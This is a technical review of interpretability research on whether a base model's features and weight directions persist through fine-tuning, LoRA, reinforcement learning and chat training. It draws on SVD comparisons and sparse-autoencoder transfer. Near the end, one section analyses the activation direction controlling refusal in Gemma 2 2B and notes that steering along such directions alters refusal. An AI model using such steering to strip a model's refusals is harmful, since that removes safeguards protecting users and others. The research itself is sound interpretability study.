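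The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, while the effective rank fell, rose and fell again. In a short warmup phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions and the models produced repetitive text. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase that followed, variance concentrated again along the leading directions. OLMo-2 7B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens, showed signs of further expansion and compression late in pretraining.

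Different abilities improved in different phases. Li and colleagues compared each Pythia model's predictions with those of a simple model that looks up the longest matching phrase in the pretraining data and counts what came next. Agreement peaked near the end of the expansion, which suggests the models were then learning short phrases. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose through both later phases. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce a fact itself, accuracy improved mostly during compression.

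A toy model with a linear feature extractor and a softmax output suggests a possible cause. It goes through the same three phases if some tokens are much more common than others and there are fewer dimensions than tokens. Gradient descent separates the common tokens first, and the strongest directions grow fastest. The rare tokens come later and have to share the existing directions, so this model already reuses old directions for new material during pretraining. The compression disappears if all tokens are equally common or if there are enough dimensions for all of them. With squared error in place of the usual loss, the activations simply expand and then level off.

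In Li and colleagues' ablation, the information OLMo-2 7B needed to answer SciQ questions was spread over the many lower-variance directions in its activations rather than concentrated in the dominant ones. Removing the 10 directions with the most variance barely changed its accuracy, from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those 10 reduced accuracy to 15.5%, and keeping the top 50 raised it only to 30.8%. Pythia models behaved similarly. Linear CKA and an SAE's unexplained variance depend mostly on the highest-variance directions, so both could change little even if later training had damaged what the model needs to answer such questions.

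Li and colleagues measured this same effective rank when they found that activations spread out under supervised fine-tuning and DPO and narrowed under reinforcement learning. They studied Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. They explain the rise in effective rank under DPO by rewriting its loss as a contrastive one, in which the model learns to tell a preferred answer from a rejected one. Contrastive losses also tend to spread out representations in image models.

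Li and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2 1B's pretraining, using a set of dialogues. Later checkpoints reached a lower loss on held-out dialogues from the same set, but not on a different set of instructions. Reinforcement learning narrowed the range of answers. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the model after 2,400 steps was more likely than its predecessor to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to do so in 256. Li and colleagues stress that changes in effective rank correlate with changes in behaviour but may not cause them.

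### How single features appear and turn

Following individual features through training requires a dictionary for every checkpoint, but separately trained SAEs often disagree even on the same model. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a chain of SAEs. Each one starts from the weights of the SAE for the previous checkpoint, so a given latent can follow the same feature as the model changes. The main results come from the fourth layer of Pythia-410M, over 154 checkpoints.

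Some latents respond to one token, such as "century", while others respond to a concept. A latent for user authentication, for instance, fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Token latents were present at the first checkpoint, before the network had learned anything, because every token adds its own embedding to the residual stream even when the weights are random. Concept latents formed later. Some started as noise and gradually came to respond to related words, while others first responded to a single token and then broadened or switched to something else.

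To measure how far a feature has formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 examples that activate its latent most strongly at the end of training. At each checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity between the activations for those examples and subtracted the average for random examples. For concept latents, this score typically started low, rose gradually without a sudden jump, and then levelled off.

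The latents' directions took longer to settle than their meanings. Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction at every checkpoint with its final direction. The cosine similarity was usually low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off at a high value late in training. Many latents' directions kept changing after the latents had begun to respond to the same things as at the end. During pretraining too, then, a feature can be decodable while its direction is still changing.

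This is qualified support for the formation claim, because the directions settle only late in pretraining. In a base model taken from the middle of pretraining, they would still be changing. The training schedule may also explain part of the settling. Pythia's learning rate falls over the run, so its weights would change more slowly towards the end even if the directions had no stable point to converge to. Later training that raises the learning rate again could cause the directions to change again.

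The method also has weaknesses. People judged what each latent meant from its top examples, and an SAE can shift slightly with further training even if the model doesn't change. Xu and colleagues report a separate check that the convergence isn't an artefact of the chain. They repeated the analysis on other layers and on models from 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but few larger models have public checkpoints at such close intervals.

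A crosscoder fitted to all the checkpoints at once avoids the chain. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this approach, taken from Lindsey and colleagues and from Ge and colleagues, to study how the token vectors g(y) change in pretraining. As in the crosscoders that compare two models, each feature has a single value per token but a separate direction for each checkpoint, so researchers can follow it as it turns, appears or fades. Much of the movement is common to many tokens, because each update pulls the correct token's vector towards the activation and pushes all the others away. The part of the movement that all tokens share adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't change the predictions, which makes movement alone a poor sign that the model has learned something.

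*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders trained on pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints and finds a shift from tokens to concepts much like the one Xu and colleagues describe. Early latents detect fragments such as "-ans" or "-ists", and later ones respond to whole groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. The "-ans" latent had 53% of its measured effect at 1 billion training tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. Features kept becoming more abstract after accuracy stopped improving, so a flat loss or benchmark score does not reliably show that they have settled.

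### Do separately trained models reach the same space?

If prediction alone determined the features, models trained from different starting points should end up with similar ones. The best-known version of this idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Its main evidence is that larger vision and language models are more closely aligned with each other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that two models count as aligned if they place the same items close together.

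The evidence supports a narrower claim than the hypothesis. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the finding that better models are more alike holds for only one measure, the overlap between each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. Researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging to. A reply by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), challenges the evidence itself. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the objection is that part of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations grow.

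Linear CKA can make unrelated representations look similar just because they have many dimensions. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so for a fixed set of texts, two unrelated random representations both have tables of dot products with large entries on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. Because the tables look alike, CKA approaches 1. Nearest-neighbour overlap isn't inflated in this way. With 1,000 texts and 10 neighbours each, two unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours, however many dimensions they had. But rotating a representation doesn't change its neighbours, so even complete overlap wouldn't show that the axes match. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) accordingly states the hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform" and treats sparse features as a further assumption.

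Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for language models in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fitted affine maps (a matrix plus a constant shift) from the residual stream of one model to that of another. The map is b ≈ Ta + c, where a and b are the first and second models' activations for the same text. Simple algebra can then convert steering vectors and probes from one model for use in the other. A steering vector v in the first model becomes Tv in the second. A probe with weights w for the second model can work on the first with weights Tᵀw and w·c added to its offset, because w·(Ta + c) = (Tᵀw)·a + w·c.

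Transferred probes and steering vectors performed nearly as well as ones made for the target model. Chen and colleagues also transferred the weights of SAEs from small models to larger ones. Starting from a transferred SAE could halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model. This suggests that the two models have many features in common, although the transferred SAE still needed training. Features for meaning transferred differently from features for the structure of text. Some loss is unavoidable when the target is wider. An affine map from a 1,000-dimensional space reaches at most 1,000 dimensions of a 2,000-dimensional one, so any feature of the larger model outside those dimensions has no counterpart in the smaller model.

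These results are evidence that the two models share a space and, to some extent, a set of features within it, but not that they share axes. The researcher chooses T to make the models agree, and an invertible T can turn any direction into any other. In the earlier example with the matrix A, the two models would match perfectly after fitting, even though the angle between the same two features is 90 degrees in one model and 45 in the other. A fitted map can therefore succeed even though the raw activations of separately pretrained models were found to have almost nothing in common when compared direction by direction.

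The persistence claim is stricter for a base model and a model later trained from it. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs should transfer without a fitted map, as if T were the identity matrix and c were zero. If they work only after a researcher fits T, later training has preserved the space but moved its axes.

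## Which directions in the weights does fine-tuning leave in place?

Further training doesn't change the shapes of a base model's weight matrices, so researchers can compare the matrices before and after it directly, without choosing texts to run through the models. Much of the evidence for the coordinate-system picture comes from these comparisons, which grew out of an older question about why a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights.

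### Fine-tuning in a few dimensions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They put all the pretrained weights into one long vector θ₀ and restricted training to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here z is a short list of d numbers that starts at zero, and P is a fixed random matrix that maps those numbers to a change in every weight. Training adjusts only z, except in one version that also adjusts a scale for each layer. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

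For RoBERTa-Large, 207 numbers were enough to reach this target on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task with about 3,700 training examples. BERT-Base, a smaller model, needed 1,608. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although the model had not trained on any of them.

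A low intrinsic dimension suggests that good solutions are plentiful around the pretrained weights. Suppose a model had only three weights. If the good solutions formed a plane, a line in almost any direction from the starting point would meet it, so training would need only one adjustable number. If they formed a line, a random line would almost always miss it, and training would need two. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore evidence that pretraining prepares a model for later tasks. But because P is random, it doesn't show that fine-tuning uses special pretrained directions, or identify which directions those tasks use.

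The finding helped to motivate low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns and learns only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

LoRA corrects a pretrained m by n weight matrix by multiplying two smaller matrices, B and A, scaling the product with a constant α, and adding the result. B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. The correction has at most r independent directions and needs r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and performed at least as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA limits how many directions the correction has, but they can be any directions, whether or not they match the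 pretrained ones.

### Leading directions that stay in place

Yu and colleagues looked instead at the directions that fine-tuning leaves in place. They factored each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, ranked the singular values from largest to smallest, and measured the cosine between the singular vectors at each rank before and after fine-tuning. They ignored its sign, because flipping both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged. Their main set contained 14 vision models and 18 language models. The language models were fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most are relatives of BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words, and none is a chat model.

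The leading singular vectors, usually the top 30, stayed closely aligned with their pretrained counterparts. Alignment was weaker in deeper layers and at lower ranks. The pattern was the same in attention and MLP matrices, and in models trained on brain recordings. These results directly support the persistence claim in weight space.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the singular values either. In the last MLP of most of the vision models, the overall relative change was below 3%. The main exceptions were two models pretrained on images with captions, where it ranged from 33% to 102%. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly by reweighting the leading directions, but it also improved performance in the models with small changes, so reweighting can't be the whole explanation.

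Yu and colleagues tested whether tasks share these directions by exchanging singular vectors between models while keeping the singular values fixed. In BERT-Base models fine-tuned on MNLI or on a question-answering task, restoring the pretrained vectors made almost no difference to performance. Replacing the top 30 vectors with those of a model fine-tuned for another task, such as judging sentiment or grammaticality, also had little effect and sometimes improved performance. Replacing them with random vectors or zeros clearly reduced performance.

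The swaps add less evidence than they seem to. If fine-tuning barely turned the leading vectors, the pretrained version and the versions from other tasks are all nearly the same, so exchanging them changes the matrix very little. Substituting random vectors changes it much more, and also breaks the right angles between the singular vectors, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Swapping 30 vectors also leaves the other 738 in a BERT-Base matrix as they were after fine-tuning, and the task-specific changes could be in those. The random replacement shows that the model needs its leading directions, but not that fine-tuning made new use of them.

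### Stability without reuse

A direction can stay in place for a purely numerical reason. Take the matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1.1, 1), which have those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In both, the leading direction is the first axis. Now add 0.5 to both off-diagonal entries of each matrix. If a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has a and b on its diagonal, with a larger than b, and c in both other positions, its leading direction lies at an angle θ to the first axis, where

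tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

For the first matrix this ratio is 1/9, so the leading direction turns by about 3 degrees. For the second it is 1/0.1 = 10, and the direction turns by about 42 degrees. The cosine between the original and new directions is 0.998 for the first matrix and 0.74 for the second, although the update was identical.

The update also changes the output for any given input by the same amount in both cases. For the input (0, 1), the output turns by 27 degrees even in the matrix whose leading singular vector has hardly moved.

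The general rule comes from a theorem by Wedin, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, apply to language models. It limits how far the subspace spanned by the top k singular vectors can turn. For an update ΔW that is small compared with the gap between neighbouring singular values, the sine of the largest angle is at most about

‖ΔW‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1})

where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update. In the first matrix this gives 0.5/9, or about 3 degrees. In the second it gives 5, and since a sine can't exceed 1, there is no limit at all. Any small update to a matrix with well-separated leading singular values will therefore leave the leading vectors nearly unchanged, whether or not the new task uses them. If the gaps are narrower at lower ranks, the rule also explains why the lower-ranked vectors turned more.

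Yu and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation. They found that the leading singular vectors changed less when the total update's singular values were smaller relative to those of the pretrained matrix, and they identify update size as the primary cause of the stability. In some cases the leading vector stayed stable even though the update was about as large as the pretrained matrix, because the update pointed along the same direction. These cases are better evidence of reuse, since a small update can't explain them. However, the alignment was confined to the leading directions, and by rank 100 it was always below 0.1. Yu and colleagues don't report a comparison of each real update with a random one of the same size, which would show how much of the stability needs an explanation beyond update size.

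They also found no consistent relationship between how stable a model's singular vectors were and how well it performed after fine-tuning. They attribute this to differences in training, since some models had learning rates so low that the pretrained layers hardly changed. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that singular vectors can be stable because the model barely adapted.

### Random labels and more pretraining data

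To show that stability depends on the task, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, once with the true labels and once with shuffled labels. Both runs used the same starting weights and images. With shuffled labels, the singular vectors turned much faster and ended much further from their pretrained directions. Yu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the stability reflects transfer of learned structure.

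The shuffled-label control doesn't rule out the numerical explanation, because the paper doesn't report matching or measuring the size of the updates in the two runs. Shuffled labels have no relation to the images, so a model can fit them only by memorising individual examples. That probably keeps the gradients large for longer and moves the weights further. The experiment shows that further training can turn the leading vectors, but not whether the cause is the lack of a meaningful task or larger updates.

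In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether more pretraining data makes the directions more stable. They pretrained the same small transformer, with six blocks and activations of 192 numbers, to reconstruct images with 60% of the patches hidden, using between 1,000 and 50,000 images. Each model then either continued the same task on 1,000 new images or learned to classify 3,000 images. In both cases, the leading singular vectors moved less in models pretrained on more data.

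Every pretraining run lasted 200 passes through its data, so the runs with more images also had more training steps. At a batch size of 64, the run with 1,000 images took about 3,200 steps and the run with 50,000 took about 156,000. The extra stability could come from the variety of the images or from the longer training, which may have produced larger weights or wider gaps between singular values. Greater stability is not always an advantage, since longer pretraining can make a language model harder to fine-tune.

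### Training with the singular vectors frozen

Yu and colleagues' most direct test of sufficiency is a fine-tuning method that keeps the pretrained singular vectors fixed. The new matrix is

W = U(Σ + A)Vᵀ

where A is zero except for a trainable block of k rows and k columns in its top left corner. They set k to 300 and applied the method to two MLP matrices in each of the last two blocks of DeBERTa-v3-base. That gives 4 × 300² = 360,000 trainable numbers, or 0.2% of the model's 184 million. They compared it with other methods on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

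| Method | Trainable parameters | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 184 million | 88.25 |
| PiSSA | 1.33 million | 89.83 |
| LoRA, two starting schemes | 1.33 million | 88.50 and 88.62 |
| Frozen singular vectors | 0.36 million | 86.73 |
| BitFit | 0.1 million | 86.20 |

The frozen-vector method comes within about 1.5 points of full fine-tuning, so a small, fixed part of the pretrained weight space can support most of the adaptation these tasks need. But PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the leading singular components and can then change their directions, outperforms both. BitFit trains only the constants added after each matrix multiplication, not the weight matrices, but comes within about half a point of the frozen-vector method and beats it on MNLI, by 89.37 to 87.45. A good GLUE score therefore isn't strong evidence for any particular set of directions. The frozen-vector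 method's shortfall doesn't show that the pretrained directions are insufficient either, because the method also left the MLPs in the earlier blocks unchanged.

The method also gives training more freedom than its description suggests, because every entry in the block can change, which lets training mix the top 300 directions as well as reweight them. For example, adding 0.5 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1.1, 1) is an update of this form, and it turned the leading direction by 42 degrees. The method holds fixed only the subspace spanned by the top 300 of the 768 directions, and the individual directions can turn freely within it.

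In a separate comparison on MNLI, Yu and colleagues trained blocks of 200 consecutive directions from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking, and performance differed only modestly. If the top directions were especially suited to learning new tasks, training only the bottom ones should have worked much worse. The result fits better with Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that even a random subspace works if it has enough dimensions.

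Yu and colleagues also tested the effect of deleting singular components. Deleting them from the top of the ranking hurt performance immediately, while in some tasks deleting more than 90% of the components, starting from the bottom, had almost no effect. This is consistent with the training result, because the trainable block can greatly strengthen a trailing component that contributes little at its pretrained strength.

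### New directions after LoRA

Some training methods do introduce new leading directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix. They called a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every pretrained vector was below a chosen threshold. They searched all the pretrained vectors because comparing only those at the same position in the ranking can give a cosine of zero when two directions have merely swapped places.

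They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, for six classification tasks, and on LLaMA2-7B, for code and mathematics. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the ten strongest vectors, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' results. LoRA produced many, including in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to 256, but the LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none. With the scaling constant α fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank. Setting α to twice the rank produced fewer of them, with equal performance on the new task.

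An intruder dimension lies within the space that the old singular vectors span, but it can combine so many of them that it closely matches none. For example, in a 4,096-dimensional space, an equal mix of all 4,096 old directions has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each. After fine-tuning, the matrix responds strongly to a combination that previously matched none of its singular directions. Intruder dimensions are therefore evidence against persistence in the weights under LoRA, but they don't show that LoRA created a new feature in the activations.

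Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether the new behaviour depends on these directions. They multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ between 0 and 1. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 lowered accuracy by only 0.1% but removed a third of the forgetting, which they measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 also removed about a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. When they weakened nearby pretrained directions instead, forgetting got worse.

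The new directions thus seem to be mostly a harmful side effect, at least at the strength that training gave them. The models hardly needed them at full strength to do the new task, so the sufficiency claim remains largely intact. But this doesn't establish sufficiency, because the weakened directions still contribute and other parts of the update remain.

LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning after one task, though high learning rates could reverse this. When RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned ones. PiSSA had the best GLUE average in Yu and colleagues' comparison, but it also produced intruder dimensions in Shuttleworth and colleagues' tests, so it doesn't reliably preserve the pretrained directions.

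### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems at first to change far fewer of a model's parameters than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, counting preference methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% were unchanged.

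A sparse update can still affect every direction. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, changing only the diagonal alters 0.1% of the entries but can act on all 1,000 dimensions. LoRA, by contrast, can alter every entry while acting on only a few dimensions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning updates had more than 99% of the maximum rank. So a small number of changed weights isn't evidence that training stayed within a small subspace, and it doesn't directly support the claim that feature directions persist.

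Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new models matched or slightly outperformed the first-run models on tests, and more than 90% of their weights were the same to within 0.00001. When runs from the same model differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the changed weights coincided, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork.

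Later work traces much of the sparsity to rounding. Models commonly store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can't represent changes much smaller than 1/256 of a weight. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.000001 is lost to rounding. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most one-step updates in Qwen3-8B are 0.000001 or smaller, while most weights are between 0.001 and 0.1. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a 30-billion-parameter model, over 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed between one synchronisation and the next, but fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 copies did. Small changes can add up in the 32-bit copy until they change the bfloat16 value, which is why whole training runs alter more of the stored weights than single steps do.

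*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor in update sparsity, because reinforcement learning typically needs smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning to remain stable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' description of most parameters as untouched.

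In their experiments on training data, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point made almost no difference. How much the weights change seems to depend more on how far the training data are from what the model already writes than on whether the method counts as reinforcement learning.

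### Learning away from the leading directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding hides small changes but doesn't explain why training favours some parts of a matrix. In their theory, each reinforcement learning step makes only a small change to the model's output probabilities. Under certain conditions, this limits the size of the weight update, and Wedin's theorem then limits how far the leading directions turn. Because the limit applies to a single step and small turns could add up over thousands of steps, they also measured complete runs.

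Zhu and colleagues found that in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning rotated the leading singular subspaces only slightly and left the singular values almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the subspaces much more, even in a pair of 14-billion-parameter models with similar performance in mathematics. The rotations were also small in models trained with reinforcement learning to act as agents or to follow human preferences. The persistence claim therefore holds better in the weights after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. But the comparison matched performance rather than update size, so smaller updates may again explain the difference.

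They also report that reinforcement learning avoids the leading directions. They rebuilt each matrix from its strongest singular components and marked the largest entries of the result as principal weights. The weights that visibly changed overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance. Rounding could produce some of this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large, and a weight of 0.1 needs roughly ten times as large a change as a weight of 0.01 for the change to show up in bfloat16. Rounding could also explain some of the overlap between separate runs, if the same small weights are the easiest to change every time.

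To test whether the pretrained weights determine where changes appear, Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that preserved the model's behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the positions of the changed weights in those layers matched those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the positions in the other layers still matched well. The positions therefore depend on how the weights are arranged, but this doesn't show that training avoided the leading directions, because a rotation would move even an equivalent update to different entries.

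Training only selected weights tests this more directly. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning progressed most slowly when restricted to the principal half of the weights. A run that trained only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely followed the unrestricted run. Rounding may also have slowed the principal-only run, for the reason given above. PiSSA, which starts from the leading components, gave no clear gain over LoRA here and often collapsed at higher learning rates. It did have the best average in Yu and colleagues' supervised comparison.

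If this account is right, the leading directions persist under reinforcement learning partly because the learning changes other parts of the weights. That supports the claim that they persist, but it fits poorly with the idea that new behaviour comes from reweighting them. The new behaviour may still depend on the leading directions, since every activation still passes through the whole matrix. We can't tell from these weight comparisons whether the new behaviour also works through pretrained features, because that depends on the activations.

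## Do chat models work with the features of their base models?

Researchers have tested whether a chat model's new behaviour uses pretrained features by applying sparse autoencoders trained on base models to the chat versions without retraining them. If chat training left the features in place, the autoencoders should still reconstruct the chat model's activations well.

### Applying an old dictionary to a new model

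In July 2024, interpretability researchers tested this on three small models. For each one, they trained an SAE on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model, using web text for both. They then scored both SAEs on the chat model's activations for more web text.

One score was explained variance, the fraction of the variance in the chat model's activations that the SAE's reconstruction captures. The other was recovered loss, which measures how well the chat model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its activations. A score of 100% means the predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0% means they are as bad as when zeros replace those activations.

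| Chat model | SAE trained on | Recovered loss | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 98.85% | 60.9% | 126 |
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% | 101 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 97.64% | 59.2% | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% | 27 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base model | 25.32% | −1499% | 219 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% | 60 |

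The base SAEs for Mistral and Qwen transfer almost perfectly to the chat models as measured by recovered loss, which compares the SAE's reconstruction with replacing the activations with zeros. Zeros raise the loss so much that any reasonable reconstruction scores well. The Mistral chat model has a loss of 1.70 normally, 10.37 with zeros and 1.80 with the base SAE, so the SAE recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%. Even a reconstruction that raised the loss to 2.13 would score 95%.

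The gap in explained variance is 8 points for Mistral and 17 for Qwen. For Qwen, which SAE is better depends on which of the two scores is used. Much of what the base SAE misses in Qwen must matter little for predicting web text, although such text rarely calls for chat behavior.

For Gemma v1 2B, the SAE trained on the base model failed on the chat model. Its error was about 16 times the variance of the activations, far worse than replacing every activation with the average. The researchers attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat versions. So features don't always survive chat training, and how well they survive probably depends on how much the weights change.

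These figures also exclude the activations with the largest norms, which made up less than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the start-of-text token. With them included, the Mistral base SAE explained only 32% of the variance in the chat model. Training it further on 5 million tokens of chat activations raised this to 65%, close to the 69% explained by a chat SAE trained on 800 million tokens.

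### The feature-drift hypothesis

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale and proposed an explanation for the result. They used the base and chat versions of six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 active per token, on three layers of each base model, using 2 billion tokens of web text.

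Changing the text and the model one at a time separated their effects. In the base model, switching from web text to chat conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Then switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the 7–8% total increase therefore came from the unfamiliar text rather than from chat training.

SAEs trained on the chat models' own activations did about 9% better than the transferred ones. Training on chat conversations gave them an advantage, but they were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, so this comparison also mixes several effects. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text would help separate them.

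The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any degradation. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models. If so, the base models may have learned some of the features they share with Qwen's chat models from dialogue during pretraining rather than from ordinary text.

One possible reason for the transfer is that the activations themselves barely change. To test this, the researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through both versions of each model and kept the tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in the late ones (medians across the models). On these tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

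‖h_chat − SAE(h_chat)‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

where both parts are averages over tokens. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The intersection ratio is the overlap of active latents, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active each time, an overlap of 0.5 means that about 67 are the same, and an overlap of 0.1 means about 18.

The researchers conclude from these results that the dictionary remains valid after chat training but that different entries become active. They call this feature drift, a change in when or how strongly existing features fire.

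An explained ratio below 1 is easy to achieve, however. The SAE reads the chat activation, and it only has to do better than a guess that the activation hasn't changed, on tokens chosen because it has. At a ratio of 0.7, the SAE's error is still 70% as large as the whole difference between the two models. The researchers cite the 7–9% degradation to rule out poor reconstruction as the cause of the low overlap, but that figure is an average over all tokens, and the degradation could be much worse on the divergent ones.

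Nor does the low overlap rule out features that have turned, since a large dictionary can rebuild rotated activations well with different latents.

### Refusal as a test of sufficiency

Base models don't reliably refuse harmful requests, and chat models learn to do so in later training. Galichin and colleagues used refusal to test whether a base model's features are enough for a new ability. Earlier work had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls refusal. Galichin and colleagues estimated this direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions.

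They then looked for base-SAE latents that were more active on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. From each set, they took the latents with the largest difference in activity. Finally, they found the non-negative combination of those latents' directions that came closest to the refusal direction.

| Number of latents | Cosine, latents chosen in the chat model | Cosine, latents chosen in the base model |
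|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents chosen in the chat model were also among the 64 chosen in the base model. The researchers take this as evidence that chat training recruited existing features for refusal. In interventions on the chat model, the direction rebuilt from its own latents affected refusal much more than the one rebuilt from the base model's latents.

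A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a combination of 64 random directions would typically reach no more than about 0.17. But the latents account for only 0.51², or about 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. The other 74% lies outside them, and the causal result doesn't show otherwise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that steering along refusal directions that differ in angle has similar effects, so an incomplete direction can still work.

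The missing part might belong to old features that the dictionary lacks. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that even an SAE trained on a chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, could not reconstruct the refusal direction from a few latents when its training text came from the web. Training a new SAE on chat data fixed this. According to Galichin and colleagues, SAEs trained on a base model can also approximate refusal directions if their training text is chat-focused. Their own SAEs were trained only on web text, which may explain the low cosine better than anything about Gemma does.

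The two lists may also overlap so little because the two models were given different text. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. The base model, which has no template, received the instruction followed by a line break. Some of the latents may have changed because of the template rather than the training. Running the base model on the templated text would show how many.

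The refusal case partly supports the claim that chat models reuse base-model features, because latents from the base model's dictionary contribute to refusal. Whether those features are sufficient is still open, because nobody has shown where the remaining three quarters of the refusal direction comes from.

### Why a base dictionary can hide new features

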